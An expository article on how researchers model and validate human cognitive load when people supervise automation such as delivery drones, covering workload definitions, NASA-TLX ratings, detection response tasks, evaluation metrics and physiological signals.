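# Modelling Human Cognitive Load in Human-AI Collaboration and Validating the Models

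## What cognitive load is and why supervisors of automation need models of it

Cognitive load is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task is using at a given time. Most researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call it mental workload. It matters wherever people oversee automated systems, such as aircraft, cars, drones and, more recently, AI assistants and agents. Supervisors miss problems when they have too much to handle in the time available, or so little to do that their attention drifts. Designers therefore build models of cognitive load. These are procedures, usually software, that estimate a person's current or near-future load from things designers can record, such as a pulse, a pattern of mouse clicks or a description of the task.

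Researchers do not agree on what such a model should estimate. *A Review of the Mental Workload Literature* (Cain, 2007) lists five definitions of workload. One is the portion of a person's capacity that a task requires, which is close to the sense used here. Another is the gap between the capacity a task needs and the capacity available, and a third is the loss of ability to take on further tasks. *Human Mental Workload* (Longo, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) collects 68 definitions and finds none that everyone accepts. In research on teaching, "cognitive load" belongs to a theory of learning that divides load by its source, such as the difficulty of the material or the way a teacher presents it. That theory plays no part in what follows.

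### One operator, several drones

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a profile in MIT Technology Review, describes a remote pilot at the drone delivery company Flytrex who watches up to 10 drones at once over the Dallas area. He follows their progress from an operations centre rather than flying them, and steps in when something goes wrong. In one case, the wind rose seconds after a take-off and he brought the drone back.

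The *task load* of an operator supervising six delivery drones is the demand that the job places on her, including the number of drones, the rate of alerts and the weather. An experimenter could set all of these in a simulator. Her *cognitive load* is the share of her capacity that the job takes up at a given moment, and a novice with the same six drones would probably have a higher one. The rest of her capacity is her *spare capacity*. *Effort* is how hard she tries, which is partly up to her, and *performance* is the result, such as parcels delivered and alerts answered in time.

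Task load, cognitive load, effort and performance do not always change together. If alerts double and the supervisor concentrates harder, her cognitive load and effort rise while her performance stays the same. If she later decides that late parcels do not matter much, her effort, cognitive load and performance may all fall even though the task load has not changed.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) shows some of this in an experiment with simulated drones. Thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones crossing a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewers then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. When the number of drones changed by only two between clips, accuracy hardly depended on the direction of the change, but the ratings did. Compared with people whose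 swarm had stayed the same size, those who had just watched a slightly larger swarm tended to rate the same number of drones as equally or more demanding, and those who had just watched a slightly smaller one tended to rate it as equally or less demanding. When the number changed by eight, accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases, while the differences in ratings faded.

Hunt and colleagues call the results for small changes modest, and naming the colour of a missing drone is only a small part of a real supervisor's work. But if the pattern holds, the same person doing the same task with the same number of drones on the screen can be under different loads, depending on what she was doing a moment before.

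### Two accounts of limited capacity

One classic account treats mental capacity as a shared pool of resources, and performance suffers when tasks together demand more than the pool holds. Suppose that watching six drones takes 60% of an operator's capacity and a radio call takes 25%. She can manage both with 15% to spare, but an alert that needs another 30% would exceed her capacity. In an early version that Cain describes, all tasks drew on one pool and their demands mostly summed, plus a constant overhead. Researchers have since replaced this strict version with multiple resource theory, which gives different kinds of processing their own pools.

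The other account treats the operator as a bottleneck. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) starts from the premise that people can solve only one complex problem at a time. They can switch quickly between problems, but the problems still form a queue. If two drones need help at the same moment and each takes 80 seconds, one of them waits 80 seconds, even if the operator has had nothing to do for the past half hour.

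The pool account predicts trouble when total demand is high, and the bottleneck account predicts it when demands coincide. To measure how much of the pool is left, a researcher might give the operator a small extra task and see how well she copes. Researchers who favour the bottleneck account will instead measure how long problems wait and what fraction of the time she is busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time.

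Neither account is complete. Cain points out that a strict version of the bottleneck, in which a person is either fully engaged or idle, is hard to reconcile with interference between simultaneous tasks, unless people somehow share their time between them. Modellers still use both accounts because each lets them calculate part of the problem.

### Why automation can overload people and underload them

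In *supervisory control*, a person monitors automated systems and intervenes when needed, instead of controlling them by hand throughout. Automation rarely removes all the human work. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) describes a considerable load on people in charge of robots with little autonomy, because they have to plan and carry out low-level actions. More autonomy makes the job more supervisory. The same review reports that both very low and very high workload can degrade performance.

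Operators become overloaded partly because automation lets one person supervise more machines. Each drone seldom needs help, but six drones will sometimes need it at the same time, especially when a gust of wind hits them all. Operators also tend to get the problems that the software could not solve.

Underload comes from the long stretches in between. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double-length jumps. Their detection rate fell by 10 to 15 percent within the first half hour. One explanation, which Longo and colleagues include in their survey, is that attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little of it, so the operator has less available when an emergency suddenly occurs. A light task load also does not always mean a light cognitive load, because staying alert for something that almost never happens can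 be tiring.

At both extremes of workload, the operator may lose *situation awareness*, her knowledge of the system's current state and what it will do next. Researchers usually divide it into three levels: perceiving what is there (drone 4 is slowing down), understanding it (there is a headwind and the battery is draining), and projecting it forward (the drone will not make it home). Cummings and Mitchell note that high workload erodes situation awareness because tasks compete for the operator's attention, and low workload erodes it because she becomes bored and complacent.

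Their own experiment suggests how much delay lost awareness can cause. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones through two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. Software logged every period in which a drone needed attention and did not have it. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue behind other drones, and 264 seconds when the operator had apparently not noticed the problem. Failures to notice made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. The software inferred these failures when a problem existed and the operator was doing nothing. That is a reasonable stand-in for lost awareness, but it would also count someone who was sitting still and thinking.

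### What people want the models for

The most modest use is to compare designs. The drone operator may answer every alert on time with either of two alert displays, but have more spare capacity for a difficult day with one of them. Cain's main reason for measuring workload is to predict how operators and systems will perform, and he gives comparing designs that yield the same performance as a further use. He also notes that certifying a new aircraft cockpit may require workload measurement.

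A comparison can also catch a design that backfires. Cummings and Mitchell tested four versions of a scheduling display, one of which highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to smooth them out. Operators with that version fixated on fixing the predicted peaks, lost track of their drones, and built up long queues late in the harder session. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the displays is uncertain, but the result suggests that displaying a forecast of load gives the operator one more thing to attend to.

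Models can also help set staffing, which for the drone company means the number of drones per operator. A simple formula, known as fan-out, starts from two times. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a drone can run before it needs help, and interaction time (*IT*) is how long the help takes:

fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

If each drone can run alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the operator can serve five others while the first one is flying, so she can handle six. Cummings and Mitchell add the time that drones spend waiting (*WT*), both in the queue and because nobody has noticed them:

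fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

Three minutes of waiting cuts the calculated capacity from six drones to three. With the data from their harder session, the correction lowered predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The 36% figure came from the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Even the corrected formula gives an upper limit, not a recommended crew size. The limit depends heavily on the task. Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* summarises research for DARPA, the US military's research agency, on one person in charge of 100 ground and air robots, with an algorithm that assessed the supervisor's overload and underload.

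The most ambitious use is to adjust automation in real time, with the software taking over some of the operator's tasks when her load is too high and handing some back when it is too low. *SAHRTA* (2020), a system for people who supervise robots, takes a similar approach. In the overload condition of its evaluation, estimated workload was lower with the adaptation than without it, except for physical workload. However, these estimates came from the workload-assessment algorithm, so they don't establish that the supervisors' actual load was lower.

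These uses place different requirements on a model. For comparing two displays, the model only needs to rank them correctly on average. For staffing decisions, it must predict how load grows with each added drone and at what point the load becomes too much. A model used to adjust automation must estimate an individual operator's current load accurately and quickly, without interfering with her work.

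### Testing a model without a direct reading of load

A *measure* is a reading taken from a person, such as a workload rating or a response time. An *estimator* is a model that combines readings to work out the current load. A *forecast* predicts load before it occurs, for example from a flight schedule, and can sometimes be made without an operator. Researchers use these terms loosely, and Longo and colleagues count predictions made without an operator as a kind of measure.

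Cain, citing earlier work, says that workload must be inferred from behaviour or from psychological and physiological processes, because nobody can observe it directly. Developers have no definitive measure of cognitive load to check a model against, so they have to choose a *criterion measure*, a stand-in against which to test the model's estimates. Any claim about a model's accuracy is therefore a claim about how well its estimates agree with that stand-in. Candidate stand-ins often disagree, and some researchers doubt that load is a single thing.

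Many laboratories avoid the choice by using task load as the label, often with the *n-back* task. A person sees or hears a series of items and reports whether the current one matches the one shown *n* steps earlier. In the series T, L, T, K, L, K, the third and sixth letters are matches in the 2-back version because each also appeared two steps before. The 1-back version of the same series contains no matches. A larger *n* makes the person hold and update more in memory, while the letters and response buttons can stay the same, so the experimenter can vary task load with few side effects.

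The n-back difficulty level sets only the task load. Someone with practice may find 2-back easy, and someone who has given up on 3-back may be under very little load. Longo and colleagues complain that many researchers use "mental workload" to mean this kind of difficulty setting, which they fix before recording any human responses.

Two numbers often summarise how well a model matches the labels. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a random high-load case above a random low-load case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Calibration error* is the average gap between a model's confidence in its predictions and how often they are correct.

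Suppose the drone operator rates ten separate minutes of her shift, five as high load and five as low. Five of the minutes were gusty and five calm. Four of the gusty minutes were high-load, and so was one of the calm ones. Three models each output a probability of high load, based only on the wind:

| Model | Output when gusty | Output when calm | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
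| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.295 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one high-load and one low-load minute, in which the high-load minute has the higher score, with ties counting as half. There are 25 such pairs. For Model A, the high-load minute has the higher score in 16 pairs and the lower score in one, and the other 8 are ties, so the AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80. Model B puts the minutes in the same order, so its AUROC is the same.

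The calibration error is the average gap between a model's output and the share of minutes with that output that really were high-load. Model A gives 0.80 in gusty minutes, and four out of five of those were high-load, so the gap is zero. It is also zero in calm minutes. Model B is off by 0.19 in gusty minutes and by 0.40 in calm ones, so its calibration error is 0.295. Real models produce many different outputs, so analysts first group them into bands, and the choice of bands somewhat affects the result.

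AUROC does not capture the difference between Models A and B, which matters if software takes over whenever the output exceeds 0.5. The software would take over during the five gusty minutes with Model A and during all ten minutes with Model B. Calibration error does not show that Model C is useless, because a model that gives the same output every minute can score perfectly when half of the minutes are high-load. Both metrics also assume that the labels are correct. If the ten labels had come from the number of drones on the screen instead of the operator's ratings, an AUROC of 0.80 would show only that the model could often distinguish a crowded screen from an empty one.

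## Choosing a measure to test the model against: ratings and secondary tasks

The labels in the drone example came from the operator's own ratings, which are only one possible criterion measure. Three measures need no body sensors: operators' ratings of their own load, their performance on a small secondary task, which shows how much capacity they have left, and their performance on the main task.

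### What a criterion measure must offer

Boehm, Matzke and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, list five properties for judging a measure. A measure is *sensitive* if it changes when load changes, and *selective* if it doesn't also respond to other things, such as a hot control room or the operator's quarrel with a colleague. Its *time resolution* is how often it gives a new reading. A *reliable* measure gives about the same reading whenever the load is the same. The fifth property is how little the measure interferes with the work.

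A measure that interferes with the operator's work also distorts the data. If pressing a button every few seconds makes the operator slower at replanning routes, the researcher is no longer measuring the load of the original job. O'Donnell and Eggemeier make this point in *Workload Assessment Methodology*, a handbook chapter for engineers, and also raise practical concerns, such as the equipment and training a measure requires. They warn that operators may ignore a procedure that seems artificial, or carry it out badly.

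The drone company cares about late parcels, but performance on the main job can fail to show a rise in load because people can make up for extra demand by trying harder. O'Donnell and Eggemeier divide the range of load into three regions. At low to moderate load, this extra effort keeps performance steady. Beyond that, the operator can no longer compensate, and performance falls as load rises. At extreme load, performance is so poor and erratic that it no longer distinguishes one level of load from another. Most practical questions concern the lowest region, where performance is least informative about load.

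Performance can also fall for reasons unrelated to load. A blurred camera feed will cause errors even when the operator has spare capacity. A good performance measure for one job rarely suits another, so a developer testing the same model on drone supervision and air traffic control would need a different measure for each. O'Donnell and Eggemeier recommend using performance to detect existing overloads, and a more sensitive measure to judge how close an operator is to overload.

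The table compares the three options, drawing on both works.

| | Main-task performance | Rating after the task | Secondary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Good in overload, poor below it | Good below overload too | Good below overload too |
| Selectivity | Also varies with skill and equipment | Also varies with expectations and results | Also varies with priorities and with clashes between the tasks |
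| Time resolution | Depends on how often the job produces a result | One reading per task | Up to one reading every few seconds |
| Reliability | Depends on the number of events | One judgement, with no repeats to average | Single responses vary, so researchers average many |
| Interference | None | Little, because the work is over | Sometimes considerable |

### How NASA-TLX works

Researchers have long used ratings as the standard for judging other measures. The most popular questionnaire by far is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) report in *Synthetic TLX* that 522 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it between 2006 and 2024. In 2024, nearly 10% of the conference's papers used it.

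Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. They argue that ratings may come closest of any measure to the essence of mental workload. They set out to solve the practical problem that people rate the same task very differently. One person who reports high workload may mean that the task was difficult, while another may mean that he tried hard. Hart and Staveland collected ratings of 10 factors in 16 experiments, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation, and used the results to choose six scales. They added weights so that the score would reflect each person's own idea of workload.

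The full procedure works as follows:

1. The operator sees each of the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that mattered more to the workload of the task.
2. The number of times she picked a scale becomes its weight, from 0 to 5. The weights add up to 15.
3. She rates the task on each scale from 0 to 100, in steps of 5.
4. The researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the products and divides by 15.

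Suppose that the drone operator gives these answers after a gusty shift:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 310 | 15 | 990 |

Her weighted score is 990 / 15 = 66.0. Many researchers skip the comparisons and use the *raw TLX*, the plain mean of the six ratings, which is 310 / 6 = 51.7. The scores differ by 14 points because physical demand, which was low since she sat through her shift, has no weight in the weighted score but counts for a sixth of the raw one.

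Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, describe the raw version as the recommended one today. The weighted score takes into account what mattered to the operator, but they point out that anyone who makes the 15 choices consistently ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Even if mental demand accounted for nearly all of the operator's load, it would get only a third of the total weight. They also cite an analysis by Thomas Nygren, who found that the lower variability between people reported by Hart and Staveland came from averaging several scales, not from the weighting.

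Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, analysed ratings from 716 simulator missions by 20 fighter pilots. They used a different weighting method, with which one pilot gave mental demand 49% of the total weight. Overall scores averaged 43.2 raw and 47.0 weighted. The plain mean of the five scales other than physical demand put the missions in almost the same order as the full weighted score, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 would mean an identical order). Part of that agreement is automatic, because both scores contain the same five ratings, but the weights evidently did little to change which missions counted as demanding. Mental demand alone had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with the weighted score, so a model could predict one well and the other only moderately.

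Small details of the form also affect the scores. Five of the scales run from low to high, but the performance scale runs from good to poor, so a low mark means success. If the drone operator thinks she did fairly well but mistakenly marks 60 instead of 40, her raw score rises to 55.0 and her weighted score to 68.7. In the doctoral dissertation *Tipping the Scales*, Taylor (2026) found that the reversed scale does lead to confusion and wrong answers. Response formats and rounding also changed the distribution of the ratings. A developer who pools TLX scores from several studies to train or test a model should therefore find out which form each study used.

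According to *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires, the original TLX document contains tests of validity but no measure of reliability. Kuo and colleagues cite later independent evaluations that support the TLX's reliability. Reliability is hard to test because an operator who repeats a task has had practice, so her load may actually be lower the second time.

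### Is the overall score meaningful?

Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, have a more basic objection to both the weighted and the raw score, which concerns what the numbers on each scale represent. Numbers on an *ordinal* scale give only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an *interval* scale, equal steps also stand for equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. They found that researchers can usually treat the six TLX scales as interval when analysing groups, but only as ordinal for an individual. They conclude that both scores are meaningless and recommend analysing each scale separately.

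In measurement theory, a comparison is "meaningless" if its truth depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose an operator rates two displays on just two scales. She gives Display A 80 for mental demand and 20 for frustration, and Display B 55 and 50. The averages are 50 and 52.5, so B seems more demanding. But if her ratings are only ordinal, the researcher could just as well replace every 80 with 95, since her ratings would stay in the same order. The average for A would then be 57.5, and A would seem more demanding.

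The problem remains even with interval scales, because ten points of frustration may not be equivalent to ten points of mental demand. If a point of frustration counts half as much as a point of mental demand, the averages for A and B become 45 and 40, and the order reverses again.

The steps on a scale may not be equal either. Babaei and colleagues describe evidence from Steven Estes that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload increases, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. The bottom of the scale is also uncertain. In a review of published scores, Rebecca Grier found two groups of people who had only waited but had scores of 12.0 and 14.8.

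Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal of Bolton and colleagues, but users of the overall score could reply in several ways. One reply is that the six ratings tend to rise and fall together. Kuo and colleagues quote Hart, who took this as a sign that the scales all measure aspects of the same thing. But ratings can be correlated without sharing a common unit, and the fighter pilots' ratings formed two clusters, one of mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and the other of performance and effort.

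The order of two displays' average ratings can reverse only if the operator rates Display A higher on some of the six scales and Display B higher on others. If the operator rates A higher on all six, A has the higher average with any positive weights and any renumbering that keeps the order of the ratings. A researcher can check for this before reporting an average.

Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, discuss "representational" and "operational" approaches to workload scales. On a representational view, the score stands for a real quantity, so any arithmetic on scores has to match how that quantity behaves. On an operational view, the score is the result of a procedure, and it is worth using if it predicts something useful, such as errors. A developer who takes the operational view can keep using the average and can claim that her model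 predicts TLX scores, but she needs further evidence to claim that it estimates cognitive load.

The objection matters a good deal for model testing because the labels are often individual people's scores, which Bolton and colleagues consider only ordinal. Developers can avoid much of the difficulty by using the mental demand scale alone. Dividing one operator's ratings into high and low requires only their order, as does calculating an AUROC from the resulting labels.

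### Ratings during the task

Another limitation of TLX, which no scoring method can fix, is that the operator fills it in once, after the task. An operator might have a 30-minute shift with 28 calm minutes and a two-minute gust in which all six drones need help. Her load would have a peak, an average and a running total, and Babaei and colleagues cite an argument that a rating after the task reflects all of these in unknown proportions. A single score also cannot show whether a model that estimates load every ten seconds identified the right two minutes as the period of high load.

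Memory and the task's outcome can also distort the rating. Hart and Staveland note that people have direct access only to their most recent impressions and must recall or reconstruct the rest. Babaei and colleagues add that failure can make a task seem more demanding. An operator who lost a drone in the last minute may rate the whole shift as more demanding than an operator who saved the drone in an otherwise identical shift.

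Single-item scales are quicker. In the Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), the operator picks one of five levels, from underused to overloaded, at regular points during the task, so researchers can plot how her load changes over the shift. The Bedford scale has ten levels arranged as a decision tree. The operator first answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the workload was tolerable, and then chooses between descriptions that refer mainly to spare capacity. The scale is modelled on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how easily an aircraft handles.

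A single-item rating avoids the problem of combining scales, but the researcher learns less about where the load came from. Boehm and colleagues mention a driving study that collected a rating every 8 seconds, and they expect questions that frequent to interfere with the main task.

Ratings of any length may also respond more to some kinds of load than to others. O'Donnell and Eggemeier describe work by Christopher Wickens and Yei-Yu Yeh, who found that some ratings depended heavily on how many tasks people performed at once and were less sensitive than performance to some changes in the difficulty of a single task. If that applies to drone supervision, an operator's rating might rise more when she also has to answer a radio than when her routes become harder to plan.

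### The detection response task

A secondary task can produce readings every few seconds without asking people to judge anything. In the *detection response task* (DRT), a person responds to a light or buzz while doing something else. Slower responses and more misses indicate less spare capacity. *Road vehicles* (ISO 17488, 2016) sets out the procedure for drivers, mainly to measure the load from activities such as using a voice-controlled navigation system at the wheel.

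The signal comes from a red light, either fixed in the driver's view or attached to her head, or from a small vibrating motor on her body. A new signal starts 3 to 5 seconds after the start of the last one. The interval is random, with all values in that range equally likely, so she cannot settle into a rhythm. Each signal lasts until she presses a button, or for one second at most. A press between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal starts is a hit. An earlier press counts as premature, and a later press or no press counts as a miss.

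The researcher calculates the average response time for hits and the *hit rate*, which is the share of signals that the person answered in time. The hit rate leaves out signals with premature presses. For example, a drone operator receives 15 signals in a busy minute. She answers 11 in time, presses too early once, presses too late once (after 2.7 seconds) and does not respond to the other two. Her hit rate is 11 / 14, or 79%.

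The two numbers should be read together. If the operator misses the signals that arrive at her hardest moments, the average response time covers only the easier ones and understates how demanding the minute was. In one on-road study, *Assessing the visual and cognitive demands of in-vehicle information systems*, 0.6% of responses came too early and 1.4% too late, so the cut-offs affected little of the data.

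A response time of 600 milliseconds means little without a baseline, such as the same person's response time when driving without using the navigation system. The ISO standard does not cover the load of driving itself, but ISO leaves open the possibility of adapting the method. Boehm and colleagues adapted it for people managing simulated drones, who pressed a foot pedal when they felt a buzz.

The pool and bottleneck accounts both predict slower responses when the main task is demanding. ISO's explanation is that planning, making decisions and holding information in mind all draw on one strongly limited resource, which it calls cognitive control. That makes the DRT more selective in principle than a TLX score, which also includes physical demand and frustration.

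This reasoning assumes that people put the main job first and answer the signals with whatever capacity is left, so researchers need to tell participants clearly which task has priority. A participant who believes the buzzes are the real test may answer every one promptly while her drones wait. Her DRT results would then suggest that she has plenty of spare capacity. Researchers can look for such shifts in priority by recording main-task performance with and without the DRT.

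### When the DRT misleads

The DRT can miss an increase in load if the main task and responding to the signals draw on different resources. Multiple resource theory predicts that such tasks interfere only a little, so the person may respond to the buzz as quickly as before even though the main task has become much harder.

The opposite error occurs when the tasks compete for the same hand or eye. ISO cautions that when a task requires one or more manual inputs per second, responses may slow because the hands are busy and not because of cognitive load. Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, note that drivers can miss a fixed light because they turned their heads. A head-mounted light solves that problem, and a vibration or sound doesn't require vision, but the person usually still has to press a button. People respond fastest to sounds, then to vibrations, then to lights,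 so response times from studies with different signals are not directly comparable.

People may also neglect the secondary task. If an operator finds the buzz annoying and stops answering it, her hit rate drops just as it would under overload. O'Donnell and Eggemeier suggest using a secondary task that is part of the job, such as answering radio calls for pilots. A drone supervisor could get routine status queries, which she would have more reason to answer than a buzz.

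Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the DRT itself disturbs the main task. In a simulator study by Stojmenova and Sodnik, people drove at a steady 130 km/h with and without signals, and with and without an n-back task. Average speed hardly changed, but acceleration became more variable with all three types of signal, and speed became more variable with the fixed light and the vibration. The signals also affected how long the n-back task took. Pupil size, which tends to increase with load, did not differ significantly. Boehm and colleagues, citing other driving studies, say that the DRT does not interfere with driving to any consequential degree. These findings are compatible if the disturbance is real but small. How small it must be to be acceptable depends on the job.

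Underload is a more serious problem for anyone modelling supervisors. Biondi (2024), in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*, points out that people respond more slowly both when they are overloaded and when they are bored or drowsy. In an on-road study of partly automated driving, he and his colleagues found longer response times and attributed them to low workload and reduced vigilance. Other researchers also found longer response times with automation but attributed them to higher workload. The DRT alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Biondi recommends considering the task's complexity and the person's experience, and collecting other evidence, such as ratings or brain recordings.

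If a developer labels every minute with slow responses as high load, a model that has learned to detect boredom could achieve a high AUROC. Automation that relied on the model would then take work away from people who already had too little to do.

Even a correct DRT reading does not measure danger. ISO gives the example of a driver who watches a pedestrian for several seconds. This may take little mental capacity, but it sharply increases the risk of a crash because the driver's eyes are off the road.

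### A direct comparison in driving

When O'Donnell and Eggemeier wrote their chapter, researchers had too few data to say whether ratings, secondary tasks or bodily signals were the most sensitive. Boehm and colleagues cite a later comparison by David Strayer and colleagues, who had people perform extra tasks of varying difficulty while driving, both in a simulator and on the road. Strayer's team collected NASA-TLX ratings, DRT responses and the brain's brief electrical response to the DRT signal, measured by electrodes on the scalp. All three measures varied significantly with workload, but by very different amounts.

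The effect size they used, partial eta squared, compares the variation between conditions with the variation that the analysis treats as error:

partial η² = variation between conditions / (variation between conditions + error variation)

| Measure | Partial η² | Variation between conditions ÷ error variation |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | .95 | 19 |
| DRT | .76 | 3.2 |
| Brain response | .33 | 0.5 |

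The figure of .95 means that the NASA-TLX ratings separated the conditions of this experiment very clearly, not that they capture 95% of cognitive load. A different experiment can give a different figure. In *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction*, another driving study with both measures, the effect of condition on the six TLX scales had an η² of 0.49.

The ratings may also have had an advantage, because people know which task they have just done, and Hart and Staveland acknowledge that preconceptions can bias ratings. Someone who expects the harder task to be more demanding may rate it that way whatever her load was. That expectation seems less likely to add 100 milliseconds to her response times. The low figure for the brain response applies to one signal that the researchers timed to the DRT, so it is weak evidence about heart rate or pupil size.

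Boehm and colleagues took the comparison as support for the DRT, even though NASA-TLX had the larger effect, because they wanted to predict changes in load over a few seconds and a questionnaire at the end of a session was too slow for that. A developer who only wants to predict which of two displays will be more demanding over a whole shift doesn't need a reading every four seconds. A rating is probably the better criterion for that purpose, because it is collected after the work is done and doesn't interrupt the operator.

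## Estimating load from bodily signals and behaviour

A questionnaire comes too late to help the drone operator during a gust, and responding to a buzz every few seconds gives her one more thing to do. Sensors can record her body and behaviour continuously without adding to her work, but no signal responds only to cognitive load. Nilsson, Bärgman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Let Complexity Bring Clarity* that every physiological measure they know of correlates with several mental states. Developers therefore have to separate changes caused by load from those caused by tiredness, stress or a brighter screen.

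### Electrical activity and blood flow in the brain

*Electroencephalography* (EEG) records voltages from the brain's outer layer, the cortex, through electrodes on the scalp. Software splits the recording into rhythms by frequency and calculates the strength, or power, of each.

Two rhythms have the clearest link to load. *Theta*, at about 4 to 8 cycles per second (Hz), tends to get stronger near the front of the head when a task demands more. Nilsson and colleagues say its function is uncertain, but it seems to reflect a need for deliberate, effortful control of thinking. *Alpha*, at about 8 to 12 Hz, is strong when people relax with their eyes closed. It usually weakens over brain areas that a task uses and strengthens over sensory areas that the task doesn't need.

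EEG follows brain activity within milliseconds, but measuring a rhythm takes longer. A two-second segment contains only 8 to 16 theta waves, and their power varies a lot between segments, so researchers average many segments.

*Functional near-infrared spectroscopy* (fNIRS) measures blood flow instead. A headset shines near-infrared light into the head and detects how much comes back out nearby. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs this light differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. When part of the cortex works harder, the blood supplies more oxygen than that part uses, so oxygenated haemoglobin rises and deoxygenated haemoglobin falls. The change takes several seconds to build up.

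Brain activity can fall when demand becomes too high. *A 3DGS-Driven Dynamic Viewpoint and Vibrotactile Framework for Subsea Teleoperation* (2026), on the remote control of underwater robots, describes this as "cognitive disengagement". Extreme communication delays, for example, can overwhelm an operator's working memory, and activity at the front of the brain then suddenly drops. An estimator that treats more activity as more load would give a low reading when the operator needed help.

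### Pupils, gaze and blinks

Two opposing muscles in the iris widen and narrow the pupil. *A Recurrent Neural Network for Attenuating Non-cognitive Components of Pupil Dynamics* links widening during mental effort to the locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells that helps control arousal and attention. The pupil begins to widen within about a second of a demanding event, so its widening is one of the faster signals of load.

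Van der Wel and van Steenbergen (2018), in *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks*, reviewed experiments in which people updated their memory, switched between tasks or held back a response, and found that harder versions typically produced wider pupils. They argue that pupil size reflects effort more than difficulty, so an operator who has given up on a hard problem might have the same pupil size as one working on an easy problem.

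Eye trackers also record *fixations*, during which the gaze rests on one spot, and *saccades*, the quick jumps between them. Each lasts a fraction of a second, but a stable average requires many. According to *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics* (Gorin, Patel and colleagues, 2024), people tend to make shorter and more frequent fixations when they have more to look at, and longer and fewer ones when they have more to think about. A gust that puts six drones in trouble on the map and also forces the operator to replan their routes might therefore leave her average fixation duration unchanged. Some of the studies in the review do not fit this pattern.

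People usually blink less when they have to watch something closely and more when they are drowsy, but blinks are too infrequent to give a quick reading. Someone who blinks 12 times a minute averages two blinks every ten seconds, but could easily blink four times or not at all in any given ten seconds by chance.

### Heart rate and sweat

Mental effort also tends to raise activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, and lower it in the parasympathetic nervous system, which supports rest. Both changes can speed up the heart within seconds.

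*Heart rate variability* is how much the time between heartbeats varies. The intervals lengthen and shorten as the body adjusts to breathing and blood pressure. When parasympathetic activity falls, these adjustments weaken and the intervals become more even. *Combining and comparing EEG, peripheral physiology and eye-related measures* (Hogervorst, Brouwer and van Erp, 2014) cites evidence that effort has its largest effect on fluctuations at 0.07 to 0.14 Hz. Each fluctuation takes about 7 to 14 seconds, so a 30-second window contains only two to four.

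This is a serious problem for live use. *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress During Real Flight* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used flight segments averaging 56 to 158 seconds, well below the recommended five minutes. The ratio of slow to fast fluctuations, a popular measure, had a reliability of 0.007, where 1 would be perfect. Simpler measures of variability were much more stable.

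*Skin conductance* rises as sweat moistens the skin. Only the sympathetic nervous system controls the sweat glands, so skin conductance is a fairly direct sign of arousal. The recording has a slowly drifting level, with brief peaks that follow events by a few seconds. Marchand, De Graaf and Jarrassé (2021) say in *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices* that the level takes several minutes to change with workload, so it would be a poor way to detect a rise in workload that lasts only two minutes.

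### Behaviour on camera

Researchers can use cameras to look for signs of load in people's behaviour. *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (Xiong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten people who assembled gearboxes with a robot arm. Software tracked each worker's head direction and hands, and used this data and the robot's state to calculate how much attention went to the parts, the instructions and the assembly area, how often attention moved between areas, and how long the hands hovered almost still while the robot was involved.

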